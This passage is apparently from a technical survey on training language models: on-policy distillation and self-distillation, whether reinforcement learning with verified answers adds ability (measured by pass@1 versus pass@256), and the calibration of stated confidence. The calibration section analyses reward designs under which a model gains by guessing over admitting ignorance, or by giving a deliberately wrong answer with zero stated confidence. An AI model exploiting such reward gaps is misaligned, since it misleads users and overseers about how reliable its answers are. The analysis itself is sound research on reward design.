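Suppose that after "3 × 17 is" the student gives 41 a probability of 0.7 and 51 a probability of 0.3, while the teacher gives them 0.01 and 0.98. If the student writes 41, the weight is ln(0.01/0.7), or about −4.2. If it writes 51, the weight is about +1.2. Both updates move the student towards the teacher. Averaged over the student's possible outputs, the weight is the negative of the KL divergence from the student's distribution to the teacher's.

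*Flash-OPD* (2026) points out that the teacher's score for a token depends only on the prompt and the text up to that token, so nothing the student writes later can change it. When a trace is scored against a known answer, "Wait" earns credit if the rest of the trace succeeds, but when a teacher scores it, "Wait" earns credit only if the teacher was more likely than the student to write it at that point. If the teacher would have continued from the mistake, as in the frying-pan example, the student learns to do the same.

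A teacher can help with recoveries that the student almost never completes, because the student needs to write only the start of a correction for training to make that start more likely. Reinforcement learning needs an entire successful recovery. But the start must still be plausible under the student's own predictions. *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a version that compares the two models only on the student's 16 most likely tokens, and notes that it never directly raises the probability of any other token, however probable that token is under the teacher.

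In on-policy self-distillation, the teacher is the same model as the student, but with extra information in its prompt. This can be the reference answer or a worked solution (*Trajectory-Refined Distillation*, 2026), or a verified successful attempt (*Multi-Rollout On-Policy Distillation via Peer Successes and Failures*, 2026). If the reference answer is 60 and the student answers 50, the teacher has evidence against the student's answer, so the model is not just agreeing with itself. But the extra information is the teacher's only advantage over the student in correcting mistakes.

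| Method | Who writes the prefix | Source of the target or score | When training favours a correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating the teacher's text | The teacher | The teacher's next token | When the teacher's text contains a mistake and its correction |
| On-policy distillation | The student | The teacher's probability for each token | When the teacher would make the correction at that point |
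| On-policy self-distillation | The student | The same model with the reference answer in its prompt | When the reference answer leads the model to make it |
| Reinforcement learning with known answers | The model | The final answer | When the model sometimes makes it and then succeeds |

Developers already combine these methods. The software in *Miles v0.1* (2026) can add the teacher's score for each token to the weight from a known answer, so a check on the outcome can counteract a teacher that accepts a consistent mistake. Fu, Huang and colleagues report that Thinking Machines, Qwen3, MiMo-V2-Flash and GLM-5 have all used on-policy distillation or something close to it. *Self-Policy Distillation via Capability-Selective Subspace Projection* (2026) notes that on-policy distillation still requires ongoing computation, since the student must keep generating text and a teacher must keep processing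 it.

On-policy distillation can also narrow the range of a student's answers. Suppose the teacher gives 49% each to two good next words and 2% to a bad one. One student puts 98% on the first good word and 1% on each of the others, and a second student gives each word a third. On-policy distillation measures the divergence from the student's side, where lower is better. The first student scores 0.63 and the second 0.68, so the measure slightly favours the student that has nearly dropped a good word. Imitation measures the divergence from the teacher's side, which gives 1.58 and 0.32 and so strongly favours the second student. Jin, Min and colleagues, in *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, found that the on-policy measure reduces variety and gives unstable signals where the teacher is uncertain.

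### New ability or concentrated answers

Reinforcement learning with known answers can narrow a model's answers too, and researchers disagree about whether it adds any ability in exchange. They usually argue from two measures. Pass@1 is the chance that a single sample is right, and pass@k is the chance that at least one of k samples is right. If a model solves a problem with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

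and the score on a test is the average over its problems. The two measures can move in opposite directions. Suppose a model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 2% of the time, and training changes these figures to 90% and 0.1%. Pass@1 rises from 16% to 45%. Pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to about 61%, because 256 attempts would almost certainly have solved the second problem before training and now do so only 23% of the time.

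Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. Trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but their base models overtook them when both were allowed tens or hundreds. On one set of problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. In another run, the share of training problems solved in one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell.

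A model given hundreds of attempts may reach a correct answer by luck. Yue and colleagues read the untrained model's solutions to the hardest GSM8K problems it had solved, and found at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 out of 25. The pattern also appeared in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass every test. They concluded that the training made existing solutions easier to sample and did not create new ones. They also argued that the untrained model already assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions, but they based this on only two problems.

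By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model trained to imitate traces from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, beat its starting model at every k tested. A teacher's traces can contain methods that the student would never have sampled, whereas reinforcement learning selects only from the student's own samples.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) reply in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that falling pass@256 does not rule out new ability. If a model gets one of eight attempts at a problem right, its estimated success rate is 1/8, and its estimated pass@256 is already 1 − (7/8)²⁵⁶, or practically 1. Further training on that problem cannot raise pass@256, but it can still make the model's answers less varied and other problems harder for it to solve. Most updates in ordinary training are on such problems.

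They tracked the problems that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable during training, but more problems went from solvable to unsolved. Chance can produce some of these changes, since a problem with a constant success rate of 0.3% goes unsolved in 256 attempts 46% of the time. They got stronger evidence by changing the training. When they updated the model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, pass@256 rose above its starting level on difficult tests.

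GRPO would learn nothing from such problems. Chen, Zheng and colleagues instead gave every wrong answer a score of −1 without subtracting the average, so each update made the sampled mistakes less likely and left more probability for everything else. This loosens the limit described earlier. A model can become likelier to recover without having recovered in training, provided that some of the freed probability goes to right answers. They built a method on this idea that gives most weight to unsolved problems, and compared it with GRPO (in per cent):

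| Training | MATH-500 pass@1 | MATH-500 pass@256 | AIME 2025 pass@1 | AIME 2025 pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.5 | 96.2 | 7.4 | 53.3 |
| GRPO | 77.5 | 93.0 | 10.8 | 46.7 |
| Weighted towards unsolved problems | 75.6 | 96.6 | 9.9 | 63.3 |

The gain in pass@256 on AIME 2025 is three problems out of 30. Stopping training early also helps pass@256. On average over two other tests, continuing from the fifth pass through the data to the twentieth lowered pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6% and raised pass@1 from 37.3% to 37.7%.

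A model that gets better at skills it already has can also start solving problems it couldn't solve before, which can look like a new skill. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) explains this by how errors compound. If a solution takes 50 steps and the model gets each right 80% of the time, the chance that at least one of 256 attempts succeeds is about 0.4%. At 95% per step, about one attempt in 13 succeeds, so at least one of the 256 is almost certain to.

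Studies of the networks' internal activity have not settled the matter. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that training changed the final output distribution but not the internal representations of arithmetic errors. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal features that had no measurable link to reasoning early in training but had a clear link by the end. Both could be right, since the first looked at how a model represents errors and the second at features of reasoning in general.

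The disagreement is partly about what counts as an ability. If one success in 256 attempts is enough, the training in these trials mostly made existing abilities more reliable and lost some, but if a model must succeed reliably, the training added a good deal. The trials used models of up to 32 billion parameters and fairly short training, so they do not show the limit for larger systems. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training with a curriculum can take a model beyond the abilities it started with.

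Training's effect on a model's mistakes depends as much on the problems the model stops solving as on those it starts solving. Yue and colleagues found that training increased the number of problems a model never solved, even though the check had never rewarded a wrong answer. Updates from other problems must have caused the increase. Checking against known answers therefore keeps training from rewarding shared mistakes, but does not guarantee that a mistake on any particular problem becomes less common.

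### Calibration and stated confidence

Training with an outside check can make a model's samples agree more often than their accuracy justifies. Suppose the answer is A for 60% of questions and B for the rest, and the model cannot distinguish the two kinds. Teacher forcing on the right answers has its lowest loss when the model gives A a probability of 0.6 and B a probability of 0.4. The model is then calibrated, because answers it gives 60% probability are right 60% of the time. If it samples from those probabilities, it is right 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time. Always answering A is right 60% of the time, so a right-or-wrong reward favours a model whose samples agree completely even though 40% of its answers are wrong.

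Majority voting would have led to the same result here because A is the more common answer, whereas the outside check rewards A for being right more often. If the model had started out preferring B, voting would have locked in B, while the check would have moved the model to A. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* warns that feedback is more vulnerable to miscalibration the less it depends on independent evidence. As the example shows, miscalibration can persist even with independent evidence when the score is only right or wrong. Yue and colleagues note that entropy typically falls during this kind of training, which is consistent with the calculation, but entropy is not a measure of calibration.

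A model can also state its confidence in words or as a number. A right-or-wrong reward doesn't depend on that statement, so it gives the model no incentive to state its confidence honestly. It also scores "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer, so guessing is at least as good as admitting ignorance. If wrong answers carry a penalty of c, guessing has a higher expected score than "I don't know" only when the chance of being right exceeds c / (1 + c), which is 50% for a penalty of 1 and 75% for a penalty of 3.

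Scoring the stated confidence gives a finer incentive. Let z be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let q be the confidence the model states. A suitable reward is

reward = z − (q − z)²

The squared term is the Brier score, which forecasters use to grade probabilities. If the answer is right with probability p, the expected reward is highest when q = p. With p = 0.6, stating 100% earns 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.20 on average, while stating 60% earns 0.6 − 0.24 = 0.36. A model that states q = p earns p² on average, so its reward still rises with its accuracy.

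Replacing the squared term with the logarithmic score would sometimes make a wrong answer the better choice. A model that had a 50% chance of being right, and reported that confidence, would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average. It could earn 0 by giving an answer certain to be wrong and stating zero confidence. Rewarding calibration alone has a similar weakness under either rule, because that wrong answer would get a perfect score.

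Scoring confidence also rewards a model for recognising mistakes that it can't fix. In the earlier example, with e = 0.3 and r = 0.1, a model that couldn't tell its good traces from its failed ones would minimise its average Brier penalty by always stating 73%. That penalty would be 0.73 · 0.27, or about 0.20. A model that recognised every failed trace could state 0% for those and 100% for the rest, and incur no penalty. A right-or-wrong reward gives no credit for recognising a mistake unless the model also recovers from it. This calculation requires the outside check to determine z. If a majority vote determined z instead, the model would learn to state the probability that its answer would win the vote.
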